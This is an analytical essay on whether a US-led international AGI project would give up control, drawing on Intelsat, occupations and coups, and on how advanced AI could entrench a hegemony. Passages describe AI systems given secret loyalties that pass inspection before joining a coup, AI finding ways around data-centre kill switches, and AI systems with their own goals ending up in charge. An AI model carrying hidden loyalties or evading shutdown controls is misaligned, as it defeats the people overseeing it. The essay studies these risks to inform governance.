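The United States could have refused these terms and kept the interim agreement in force indefinitely. The new agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the member countries, together holding two-thirds of the shares, and the United States held more than half of them.

The United States agreed partly because it needed the other members. A global telephone network requires ground stations all over the world, and other governments had to build them or let Americans do so. The United States also needed radio frequencies, which countries allocated in an international body where each had one vote. Any Intelsat member could leave on three months' notice. Washburn thought that Comsat's managers saw more and more countries joining and recognised that Intelsat would have to change.

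The United States had also already got much of what it wanted. It had chosen satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which suited developing countries because the ground stations for them are cheaper. Once the network covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, a majority on the committee mattered less to the United States.

The United States kept the largest vote, and the 40 per cent limit did not reduce its share of ownership. The headquarters stayed in Washington, and Comsat kept its management contract for another six years. The agreement did not cover separate satellites for national security, so the American armed forces gave up nothing.

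The United States also had the rockets. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to Comsat's president in January 1971, explained that the United States would promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of the Intelsat assembly first found that the satellite would do no serious harm to Intelsat. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected. Under the final agreement, members could ignore the assembly's findings without penalty, but a country without a rocket still needed someone to launch its satellite. When the United States launched Symphonie, a French and West German satellite, in 1974, it insisted that the two countries not use it commercially. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

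The 1964 promise still mattered because it made the United States hold the talks. The members met the deadlines for the report and the conference, where it was clear who had to act, but missed the target for finishing the talks, which was no particular member's responsibility.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill set out his design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and only tentatively thinks such a project is desirable. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, which is a stricter definition than most.

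The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip-making. Members would agree not to train the most advanced AI models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The main idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States "call the shots day to day" while giving other countries real influence over a few important decisions.

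Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train advanced models on their own. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could also buy shares, but without votes.

A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include what values and limits to build into the AI, when to release it, how to enforce the project's rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

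Two physical safeguards would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder part of the decryption key, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights.

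In the draft treaty, the whole arrangement is interim. The members would have to replace it with a permanent settlement within five years of building AGI, and by 2045 at the latest.

### Who could change the terms

If every share carries a vote, the founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. The eight founders other than the United States would average slightly less than 2 per cent each, so if one of them refused, the rest would probably need votes from outside. But the United States could block any major decision alone, because everyone else together would have 48 per cent. It could also block any attempt to enforce the project's rules against it, and a new settlement if the members treated that as a major decision.

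Companies' shares would not carry votes, however, and MacAskill does not make clear whether unsold shares or those reserved for non-members would. The percentages change a good deal depending on what one assumes about these shares.

| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 58% | 74% |
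| All except the 23 points for sale | 68% | 87% |
| Only the founders' 67 points | 78% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the votes. This would happen if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points for sale. It would also happen on the project's first day, before any had been sold, if unsold shares carried no votes. The separate vote among the founders would then be the only limit on American control of major decisions.

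The draft treaty leaves out that separate vote, the switches and the divided weights. This may be an oversight in an unfinished draft, but as worded, the United States could in some circumstances amend the treaty alone and even change the deadline. Intelsat's rule that no member could hold more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it owned, would prevent this.

The size of the American share also weakens one of MacAskill's arguments for a coalition of democracies. He argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, partly because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the leader in the middle of the group almost certainly will not. But a member with 52 per cent of the votes decides every ordinary question, whatever the other members want. If an American president wanted to be a dictator, the other founders would depend on the rules for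 major decisions and on the switches for protection.

### A world government with an end date

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar say they want the arrangement to be interim because the project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide what it should do and whom it should obey, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. If AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

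They do not claim this is certain. It depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on whether the project needs outside help during that time. Other countries might also stop it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. But they think it is likely enough that governments should take it into account when designing the project. Since nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, they would rather have people do it later, with the help of advanced AI, than make the first board permanent. Soares gives a similar reason for leaving the long-run future open.

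The proposal would also fix each country's votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or by raising children with robots. But fixed votes would also preserve the American majority, whatever happened to the rest of the world. After 1973, Intelsat tied votes to use of its satellites, so a member's share could fall as other members' use grew.

MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the winning project might give power back, "but that would be the project's choice". If AI improves so quickly that the project becomes a world government, other countries can no longer insist on a new settlement to replace the interim arrangement, though that is when they most need one. They can insist on one if AI improves slowly enough for them to keep up, but it matters less then because no world government exists.

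A deadline might still help within the project, because the eight other founders might hold the United States to its word even if no outsider could hold the project to its promises. But those founders could also agree with the United States that they should all stay in charge. Countries outside the project would have some shares, cheap access to AI, and promises that the project would not violate their sovereignty, but they would not hold any switches.

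### If the deadline passes

The draft treaty does not specify what happens if the members reach the deadline without a new agreement. The outcome of the talks would depend largely on that default, because each member would compare any offer with what it would have if the talks failed.

If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52 per cent by refusing every proposal, without having to break the treaty or even admit that it wanted to stay in control. Intelsat's members got a new agreement anyway because the United States still needed them.

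If the treaty simply expired, the members would lose the agreement that stopped them from racing one another. The United States would have half the data centres and probably the companies that had built the AI on its territory. It would be better able to manage alone than the other members, so they would have more reason to make concessions as the deadline approached.

The members could instead agree now on what would replace the interim terms. For example, the American share might fall automatically to 40 per cent, and the United States might no longer be able to block decisions alone. It would then have a reason to negotiate, because it would lose votes if it refused. But somebody would still have to make it comply when it was outvoted.

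The start of the five years could also cause trouble. Under the draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when somebody has developed AGI. Appointing this committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose its members. They might delay the decision by pointing to some economically useful task that AI still did badly, much as British officials in Egypt could always find more work to finish before leaving. The 2045 date limits how long they could delay, since it doesn't depend on the committee's judgment.

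The draft also lacks the intermediate steps that worked for Intelsat. It assigns nobody to write a report or call a conference, and sets no date for either. These steps would be easy to add and would show the other members early whether the United States was stalling.

### Switches and keys

Until the new settlement, the founders would in effect hold the project's AI in escrow. Cryptographers can divide the key to the encrypted weights into nine pieces so that any six reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing. Thieves or a single government could then not use a stored copy of the weights if they took one. But the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the computers would be in the United States, where American soldiers could occupy the buildings, disconnect the switches and try to copy a running model.

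MacAskill concedes that the United States might never accept switches that let foreign leaders shut down its data centres. In a milder version he mentions, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The United States would find this easier to accept, but it would also keep its chips after a quarrel, and those might be enough for it to carry on without the others.

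Even if the switches worked perfectly at first, they could become inadequate as the project's AI improved. A model that can do AI research can help train a successor, and the founders would have to divide the successor's weights too and install switches in every new data centre. An AI system much better than people at finding security weaknesses might find a way around the switches if whoever controlled it asked it to. The other founders would have to trust that nobody had asked it to, or check using AI that they controlled themselves.

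Using a switch would also do more damage as time passed. In the first year, shutting the project down might delay some research. Ten years later, it might stop hospitals, power grids and the founders' own defences. A threat to use the switch would then be hard to believe, especially from a small country that depended on the same system.

The switches would therefore give the other founders the most protection soon after AGI arrives, before the project has a decisive strategic advantage. Yet the treaty would allow another five years for a settlement. MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that AI software could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, in which case five years would be much too long. Another proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States pause development for a month when AI crosses an agreed threshold, and call other countries together to draft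 treaties. A month is very short for such talks, but the countries would at least negotiate while they could still stop one another.

### Where the analogy fails

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that some differences between satellites and AGI make the Intelsat model easier to use for AGI. The benefits of AGI could be so large that even a small share would be worth having, so other countries could more easily accept American leadership. The United States also needs its allies more than it did in 1964. It had most of the satellite technology then, but for AI it depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and on chips from Taiwan. Other countries could threaten to withhold these supplies unless the United States agreed to share control.

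These points help to explain why the United States might sign such a treaty, but not why it would later give up its majority. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign chips could end once the United States owned enough of them. MacAskill wants China to be able to join, so Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder and would have no founder's vote or share of the key. He tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". If the United States joins for that reason, it will probably have the same reason to keep its votes when the interim period ends.

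Intelsat's members could also find substitutes. Some countries launched domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its monopoly was already becoming less valuable when the United States gave up control. The AGI project would forbid its members to build the most advanced AI elsewhere and would exclude countries that did so from AI-related trade, so its monopoly might last much longer.

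Most importantly, control of Intelsat gave the United States no power to coerce the other members. If France had quarrelled with Comsat in 1970, its transatlantic telephone calls might have suffered, but the United States could not have used the satellites to disarm the French army. When the United States gave up its majority, it lost some influence over contracts and prices but was no less safe. A country that gave up control of superintelligence might be trusting others with its survival, and it would have to do so while it was strong enough to refuse.

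Intelsat's weaker members also gained bargaining power over time. The Europeans accepted a poor agreement in 1964 because they expected to be stronger when they renegotiated it. In an AGI project, the interim period could instead make the strongest member even stronger. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. The same expectation would give the other founders a reason to insist on good terms at the start.

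## Why some rulers left and others stayed

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat three years late, a short delay for temporary rule. Britain took 74 years to leave Egypt, and Augustus never gave up his command. The table shows the terms on which each ruler held power and what happened afterward.

| Ruler | End condition | Who judged? | Who could enforce it? | Years promised | Years taken | What the ruler kept |
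|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Roman dictators | Task done, or perhaps six months | The dictator, in public view | Other officials and citizen soldiers | Up to ½ | Usually ½ or less | Nothing |
| Augustus, from 27 BC | Ten years, or provinces pacified | The Senate, on paper | Nobody | 10 | Never left (died after 40) | Everything |
| Britain in Egypt, from 1882 | Secure order | Britain | Rival powers, weakly, until 1904 | None stated | 74 | Four reserved powers from 1922, nothing after 1956 |
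| United States in the Philippines, 1916 pledge | A stable government | The president and Congress | Nobody outside the United States | None stated | Replaced in 1934 | Full control until 1935 |
| United States in the Philippines, 1934 law | A fixed date | Nobody needed to | Nobody outside the United States | 12 | 12 | Business rights until 1974, bases until 1992 |
| United States in Japan, from 1945 | Disarmament and a peaceful, responsible government | The United States | Nobody outside the United States | None stated | 7 | Bases, and Okinawa until 1972 |
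| United States in Okinawa, from 1945 | Peace and stability in the Far East | The United States | Nobody outside the United States | None stated | 27 | Most of its bases |
| South Africa in South West Africa, from 1920 | None until the United Nations ended the mandate in 1966 | The United Nations, which South Africa ignored | Nobody, until war and lenders raised the cost | None stated | 70 | Walvis Bay until 1994 |
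| Italy in Somaliland, from 1950 | Ten years | Nobody needed to | The United Nations, mainly before Italy returned | 10 | 10 | No formal powers |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1946 offer | Adequate international controls | A UN commission with a friendly majority | Nobody | None stated | No handover | All its bombs |
| United States in Intelsat, from 1964 | A new agreement | The members, by negotiation | Members who could leave or stop cooperating | About 5 | 8½ | Up to 40% of the votes, and management until 1979 |

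Most rulers who said how many years they would rule left roughly on time. The exception is Augustus, who could get the Senate to renew his command whenever it ran out. Rulers who gave no time limit but eventually left did so after 7 to 74 years. But a ruler who is ready to leave finds it easier to set a date, so these figures don't show that setting one makes rulers leave.

Outside enforcement explains less than one might expect. The United States gave up governing the Philippines, Japan and Okinawa although nobody could have forced it to leave, and it kept bases in all three.

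### The causes of exit, in order

Ranking the causes means guessing what each ruler would have done without them, so the order here is a judgment.

The first reason some rulers left is that they depended on other people's cooperation. Early Roman dictators needed citizen soldiers and fellow officials. The United States wanted a friendly population around its bases in Japan, and it needed other governments to build ground stations for Intelsat. Force would have undermined this cooperation. The United States could have occupied Japan for another ten years, but that would not have made Japan a willing ally.

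Britain decided to leave Egypt in 1954, and South Africa decided to leave South West Africa in 1988, because staying had become more expensive. Both had already borne the expense for decades, so it does not explain the timing by itself. Britain agreed to go once its commanders no longer considered the Egyptian base vital, and South Africa did so once the war had grown and it could borrow less.

The United States left the Philippines because American interest groups stood to gain from leaving. The farmers and unions behind the 1934 law would have objected if Congress had gone back on the independence date. Their motives were selfish and sometimes racist, but these groups made the promise more reliable than goodwill would have.

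Egyptians won partial independence in 1922 by resisting British rule. Resistance also made it harder for Britain to stay in Egypt after that, for South Africa to stay in South West Africa, and for the United States to keep governing Okinawa. But it never drove out a ruler that still had strong reasons to stay and the means to do so. The Filipinos lost their war against the Americans, and in South West Africa, SWAPO fought for 22 years before South Africa agreed to leave.

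A rival that catches up can end a monopoly without any handover. The Soviet bomb of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States kept its weapons and built many more. The prospect of a rival can be more useful in negotiations, as it was to the Europeans in the first Intelsat talks.

Law was most effective against Italy, which needed the General Assembly's permission to return to Somaliland, and least effective against South Africa, which already controlled South West Africa. Legal rules seem to remove rulers who are weaker than those enforcing the rules, so they would not help much against a hegemon.

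The death or replacement of leaders comes last because it sometimes helped end a ruler's hold on power and sometimes prolonged it. Assassins killed Caesar for ruling Rome without an end date, but 17 years later Augustus became its first emperor. The American election of 1920 set back Philippine independence.

### What the pledge added

In these cases, no pledge got a ruler that had strong reasons to stay to leave. When rulers were willing to leave, pledges did affect how they left, mostly by giving officials a task with a deadline, as the Intelsat agreement did.

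A pledge also gave opponents something to quote, as Gladstone found in Parliament, but the embarrassment was never enough to end an occupation.

The longest-lasting effect was on legal claims. Britain put off declaring a protectorate over Egypt until 1914, and South Africa never formally annexed South West Africa. A country that has not claimed a territory can leave it without giving up part of itself, which makes leaving easier to defend at home.

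### Occupations since 1815

Anyone can pick cases that suit a theory, so it helps to look at larger sets. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) examines military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. It defines occupation as a state's temporary control of another territory, with no claim to a right of permanent sovereignty there. The occupier must intend from the start to leave, though it need not name a date. Edelstein searched the aftermath of every war in a standard database, added occupations that had not followed a war, and left out colonies, brief interventions and United Nations missions. This gave him 24 cases to judge and four that were too recent to judge.

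Edelstein counted an occupation as a success if it protected the occupier's interests well after it ended and the benefits to the occupier outweighed the drawbacks. Of the 24 occupations, 7 succeeded, 4 had mixed results and 13 failed. Six of the successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Success in this sense has little to do with whether the occupier kept its promises. Okinawa counts as a success after 27 years of American rule. The Philippines count as a failure, partly because the occupation was long and costly and antagonized Japan.

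The dates he gives are more useful here than his judgments of the occupations. Of the 24 occupations, 23 had ended by the time he wrote, after a median of ten years. The exception was Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza.

Part of this apparently encouraging result comes from the definition. Edelstein left out the French mandates in Syria and Lebanon because the French seemed to regard their presence as permanent and to have promised independence only for show. The count can therefore exclude rulers that promise to leave but never mean it. People dealing with a would-be hegemon can't make the same exclusion, because they don't yet know whether its promise is sincere.

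Edelstein attributes most failed occupations to a conflict over time. An occupier needs years to build a government that will not threaten it, but the longer it stays, the more the occupied people resent it. Even a small nationalist minority can make the occupation too expensive. Meanwhile, voters and politicians in the occupying country see bills and casualties but few results, and want to leave. The Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, which summarizes Edelstein's later book on 26 cases, describes the same paradox. Staying also gives the occupier new reasons to stay. The United States prolonged its 1915–1934 occupation of Haiti partly to protect Americans who had invested in Haitian bonds.

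People can tolerate an occupier for longer if their country is so damaged that they want help, if both sides fear an outside threat, or if they believe the occupier's promise to leave. The shared threat matters most in his data. Occupier and occupied faced one in seven of the cases, and six of those occupations succeeded while the other had mixed results. Of the eleven cases with no such threat from outside or within, only one succeeded. A shared threat makes people put up with a foreign ruler, but this also removes one of the pressures on the ruler to leave. AI would be such a threat if the people under the hegemon feared it too.

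Edelstein rated the promise to leave as highly credible in only six of the 24 occupations. Four of those six succeeded, compared with none of the twelve in which the promise had little credibility. But three of the four successes also involved a shared outside threat, so the figures can't show how much each factor contributed. He also accepts that promises are more believable when an occupation is going well.

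Credibility made less difference to how long occupiers stayed. By his dates, the occupations with highly credible promises lasted a median of 8½ years, compared with 10 for the finished ones with the least credible promises. The groups differed most at the extremes. The three longest occupations, Egypt, the West Bank and the Philippines, were all among those with the least credible promises, even though Britain repeated its promise to Egypt many times.

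He considers deadlines of little use. An occupier in firm control usually faces no consequences for missing one, and if people do believe the deadline, groups that dislike the occupation can wait for the occupier to leave. NATO's force in Bosnia was supposed to leave within twelve months of arriving in 1995. According to an analyst he quotes, the deadline encouraged the former enemies to prepare for their next battle. NATO troops were still there when he wrote.

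Edelstein prefers that occupiers return power in steps as the occupied people cooperate. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, handing the south to Italian officials as the front moved north. This gives people early evidence that the occupier intends to leave. But it also lets the occupier judge whether the people have cooperated enough, which is how Britain stayed in Egypt.

The Philippine case suggests that he is too skeptical of deadlines. He gives the American promise a single low rating from 1898 to 1945, which hides the change in 1934. By his own reasoning, a deadline is believable if missing it would harm the occupier, and farmers and unions could have punished Congress for missing this one.

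Leaving early can also fail if the ruler keeps a right to return. The United States withdrew from Cuba in 1902 but kept the right to return if there was serious unrest. That gave the Liberals a reason to cause unrest after they lost the 1905 election, and American troops were back in 1906. Salisbury had wanted a similar right in Egypt.

### Coups that promised elections

Leaders of military coups often promise to hand power back. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) defines a "promissory coup" as one whose leaders overthrow an elected government, claim to be defending democracy, and promise elections. Its *Supplemental Material* (Bermeo 2016) lists 35 coups in democracies from 1958 to 2014 and classifies them by their leaders' first formal statements. Leaders made such a promise in 8 of the 22 listed coups up to 1989 (Bermeo's text gives 7 of 21) and in 11 of the 13 after 1989.

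She then followed twelve coups from 1990 to 2012. She lists one of them, in Fiji in 2000, as having made no promise. Eleven led to elections, and in Haiti foreign intervention put the elected president back in office. The wait for elections ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji after its 2006 coup. Coup leaders or their favourites won six of the elections, and their opponents won five. Only Lesotho later recorded a substantial improvement in political and civil rights.

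Almost all these rulers kept their literal promise, but about half kept power or passed it to a friend. This matters for anyone drafting a pledge for an AI hegemon, because a promise to hold a vote is much easier to keep than a promise to give up control, especially if the ruler can shape the vote.

The promises also benefited the people who made them. *Our rule is only temporary* (Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues, 2023) compared coups with and without a statement that military rule would be temporary. Such statements reduced protests at home and hostile reactions abroad after the Cold War, but not earlier. A promise to leave can therefore reduce the pressure on a ruler to do so.

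Many people accept temporary rule that they would refuse if it were permanent. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) analysed surveys from 39 African countries. Among people who opposed military rule as a form of government, 56 per cent would still accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Newer data from 22 of the countries suggest that most people want the army to leave once it has removed the offenders.

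Other studies count all coups, whether or not their leaders promised anything. *Electoral Reversals* found that 74 per cent of coups after 1990 led to competitive elections, whereas most earlier coup leaders kept power. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* reports a stricter test by Justin Hoyle and a fellow political scientist. They found that in half of 32 cases worldwide between 1989 and 2017, the army gave up executive power and did not interfere in the next election.

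Since 2020, African coup leaders have become much less likely to hand power to civilians. From 2002 to 2020, the median coup leader there did so after 22 days, according to Yekple and Mitkov. Some of these exits were for show, as soldiers would occasionally step down and then run in the election (Powell 2024, *The Return of Military Regimes*). But none of the eleven African coups between 2020 and 2025 has brought back civilian rule. The leaders in Chad and Gabon held elections only to confirm themselves in office.

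Two recent juntas promised elections by a set date and then postponed them. Ibrahim Traoré, who seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2022, promised elections by June 2024 and then moved them to 2029. In April 2026 he told people to forget about democracy, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (2026). In Guinea-Bissau, the officers who took over in November 2025 promised a one-year transition, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). They scheduled elections for 6 December 2026, but ten days before the vote, on the anniversary of the coup, they postponed it by nearly two years. Their decree cited a lack of the necessary "technical, material and financial" conditions, according to allAfrica's *Report de deux ans de la présidentielle initialement prévue le 6 décembre* (2026).

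A deadline can make it harder for a ruler to stay only if the ruler needs someone else's agreement to move it. This may be part of the reason the Philippine handover date held and Guinea-Bissau's did not. Delaying Philippine independence would have required both houses of Congress to pass a new law, while the head of Guinea-Bissau's junta could move the date by signing a decree.

Why some juntas leave is less clear. In the twelve transitions that Hoyle and his colleague studied closely, the army's unity mattered most. A junta tended to leave if staying would have divided the army, and to stay if most officers gained from its rule. Public protest also made juntas more likely to leave. Yekple and Mitkov cite a similar finding by Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch that coups were more likely to lead to democracy when large popular movements accompanied them. Today's juntas in Mali and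 Burkina Faso have made such movements very dangerous to join.

Researchers disagree about the effect of outside pressure. In 2000 African governments agreed to suspend any country after an illegal seizure of power. *Understanding Africa's Coups* reports that coup attempts then ran at less than half their earlier rate until 2017, and attributes the rule's loss of force to the African Union's failure to apply it consistently. But Hoyle and his colleague found that neither dependence on aid nor membership in an organisation with anti-coup rules had a discernible effect on whether juntas left. Both could be right, since the threat of suspension might deter some officers from seizing power without removing those who already have.

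### How far the evidence reaches

The eleven cases in the table are far from independent. The United States is the ruler in six, and several of the exits happened in the same few decades, when most empires were breaking up. The table also includes only cases where someone made a pledge and left good records of it. Without a comparable set of rulers who promised nothing, it can't show how much difference a promise makes. Bermeo's list included coups with no promise, but she followed up almost only the promissory ones.

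The ranking of causes is also uncertain because they usually occurred together. South Africa faced a war, a shortage of credit and an arms embargo within the same few years, and we can't know what would have happened without one of them. With different cases, dependence on cooperation would probably still rank near the top, but the order of the middle causes could easily change.

None of these rulers had a decisive advantage over the whole world, which is the largest gap in the comparison with AI hegemony. Britain had European rivals, South Africa had creditors, and even the United States in 1946 could not have disarmed the Soviet Union without a terrible war. Coup leaders control one country and must keep their own soldiers loyal. Augustus came closest to having no rival inside the world he governed, and he stayed in power until he died.

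## How advanced AI could make a hegemony permanent

Augustus ruled until his death in AD 14, but he had to keep his soldiers loyal. An AI hegemon might not need loyal soldiers, and it might not die. AI could also weaken most of the other pressures that made past rulers leave, though some more easily than others.

### Ruling without people

Rulers who gave up power mostly did so because they needed other people's cooperation, and this is the check on their power that AI threatens most directly. A president who wants to ignore an election result today needs soldiers to guard the ministries and officials to keep paying salaries, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways around this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The people who build AI systems could give them a secret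 loyalty, so that military robots pass every inspection and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves.

Anthropic similarly writes, about the Chinese Communist Party, that the need for human enforcers has limited authoritarian rule in the past and that powerful AI may remove this need. With such AI, a democratic hegemon may also no longer need the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help it keep power after the promised handover date.

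A hegemon would probably depend on foreign suppliers for longer than on its own soldiers, because it could copy obedient software within hours but would need years to build its own mines and chip plants.

Staying in power would also become easier. South Africa left Namibia partly because white conscripts were dying and banks had stopped lending, but a government with robot troops would have no conscripts to lose, and if AI did most of the work, it might not need loans. If machines also grew the food, the government would need farmers only for their votes, so interest groups like the American farmers of 1934 would lose their influence once those votes stopped counting.

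*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines why past governments fell. Some rebellions succeeded because soldiers or police joined them or stood aside, which loyal AI systems would not do. Others succeeded even though the government's supporters stayed loyal, but that would be much harder against AI systems that far outnumbered the rebels. Foreign countries brought down other governments. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it ended after twelve because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime by being better places to live. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. If a hegemon ran every country, there would be no foreign country to defeat it or to show its people a better life.

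Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people did not age, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. Caplan, however, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both may be right, since a regime can outlive its founder but abandon his ideology. AI could also prevent this kind of change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI system to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

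### Keeping the same aims

Even governments that last for centuries usually change their goals. A permanent hegemony would have to prevent this, and Finnveden and colleagues describe how it might do so.

The ruler first has to record its aims. A written text is a poor record, because nobody can ask the author of an old text about a problem she never imagined. An AI system could spend years learning what the ruler wants, discuss many hard cases with the ruler, and then be stored until it is needed as a judge. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

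Stored data decays, but extra copies can make up for it. Suppose that each copy of a file has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given bit (a 0 turned into a 1, or the reverse), and that errors in different copies are independent. The majority of three copies will then be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. The hegemon would have to spread the copies over several continents, since one earthquake could destroy everything in a single building.

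The hegemony then needs AI staff that keep following the recorded aims. AI systems that work for years must keep learning, which might change their goals. The hegemony could therefore reset them often to a tested state, or give several of them the same question and follow the majority. In an unprecedented situation, it could start a fresh copy of the AI judge. An AI doing research would need approval from copies of itself that had spent much less time on the subject and so had less chance to drift from the aims. If an argument kept unsettling the judges, the hegemony could keep every system away from it. A very cautious regime might even end progress in philosophy and technology.

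Finally, the hegemon has to stop people from overthrowing it. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, so an AI guard who watched one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the guard would cost less than $900 a year after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a hegemon would need to watch people this closely. It might only have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill adds that a ruler who could design the next generation, most of whom would probably be AI, could make them approve of the regime and then would not have to watch them at all.

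The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that living for a long time does not keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can survive indefinitely, but their values often change, and software deteriorates even though it never dies. One answer is that an AI system, unlike a nation, could be restarted from a saved copy. Still, Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about drift than about the rest of their argument, because they cannot rule out every way an AI system's goals might shift. The scheme also depends on somebody solving the alignment problem first. If nobody does, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with their own goals to end up in charge, leaving no human ruler able to keep or break the promise to hand over power.

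They argue only that such a regime is possible, not that anyone will build one. They think it could last for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation.

### The yearly chance of ending

A regime can remain in power past any promised handover date without being indestructible. If its rule has the same chance, h, of ending each year, it will last 1/h years on average, and the chance that it is still in power after t years is (1 − h)^t.

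| Yearly chance of ending | Average length | In power after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 100 years | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The last two rows look almost the same after ten years, so people living under a hegemon could not tell from a quiet decade whether it was likely to last for centuries or millennia.

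When a regime can end for several unrelated reasons, its yearly chance of ending is roughly the sum of the chances from each. For example, a regime might have a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, with 2 percentage points coming from disobedient soldiers and officials, and 1 each from rebellion, foreign rivals and fights over the succession. If AI removed the first two causes, the regime's average length would rise from 20 to 50 years. If it removed everything except foreign rivals, the average would be 100 years. AI would have to remove nearly every cause for a regime to last a thousand years, so people who want a handover don't have to save every old check on power, because even one that kept working by itself would make a large difference.

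A regime's yearly chance of ending would probably change over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime could become more stable in steps, first making itself likely to last a few decades and then using those decades to secure a few centuries. Suppose that the yearly chance of ending starts at 5 per cent and halves every ten years. About 40 per cent of such regimes would fall in the first decade, and about 36 per cent would never fall. Of those that do fall, more than four-fifths would do so within twenty years. A handover promised for year thirty would therefore come due after most of the pressures that might have enforced it had passed.

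### How a sincere ruler comes to stay

Owen Cotton-Barratt's thought experiment, *So you've taken over the world*, gives advice to a ruler who never wanted the job. The ruler heads an AI project that is a few weeks ahead of its competitors when its AI begins to improve very quickly. To avoid an estimated 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, the project cripples its rivals' research with cyberattacks. Some months later, it has enough robots to control the world. Cotton-Barratt thinks something would have gone horribly wrong by this point, but asks what the ruler should do next.

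Each extra day the ruler stays in power adds to the wrong, but a rushed handover could give the same power to somebody worse. Cotton-Barratt suggests that on the first day the ruler choose a council and give it a short constitution, under which the council takes over after a month unless the ruler amends the plan. This is a good precaution in case the ruler has a stroke, but a poor one if the ruler decides to keep power, because the ruler can keep amending the plan, just as Guinea-Bissau's junta could move its election by decree. Once the council is in place, Cotton-Barratt thinks the ruler should move gradually to a form of government that nearly all sensible people feel good about. He sets no date for this because he does not want anyone to rush the important decisions.

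A careful ruler could keep postponing the handover for a long time. Suppose a ten-year hegemony does 1 unit of harm, so one more year does 0.1, and a botched handover would do 90. If another year of preparation makes a botched handover just 1 percentage point less likely, it reduces expected harm by 0.9 units, nine times the harm done by the extra year. By the same calculation, delay will look better every year until there is almost nothing left to improve. But this ignores the chance that the ruler or a successor will stop wanting to leave. If that chance is 3 per cent each year, only 54 per cent of rulers who began sincerely will still want to leave after twenty years.

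Advisers may not correct this mistake, because people in the ruler's power will be afraid to bring unwelcome news. Cotton-Barratt suggests protecting some advisers so securely that the ruler could not destroy them even in anger, so that they would be free to tell him when he should give up power.

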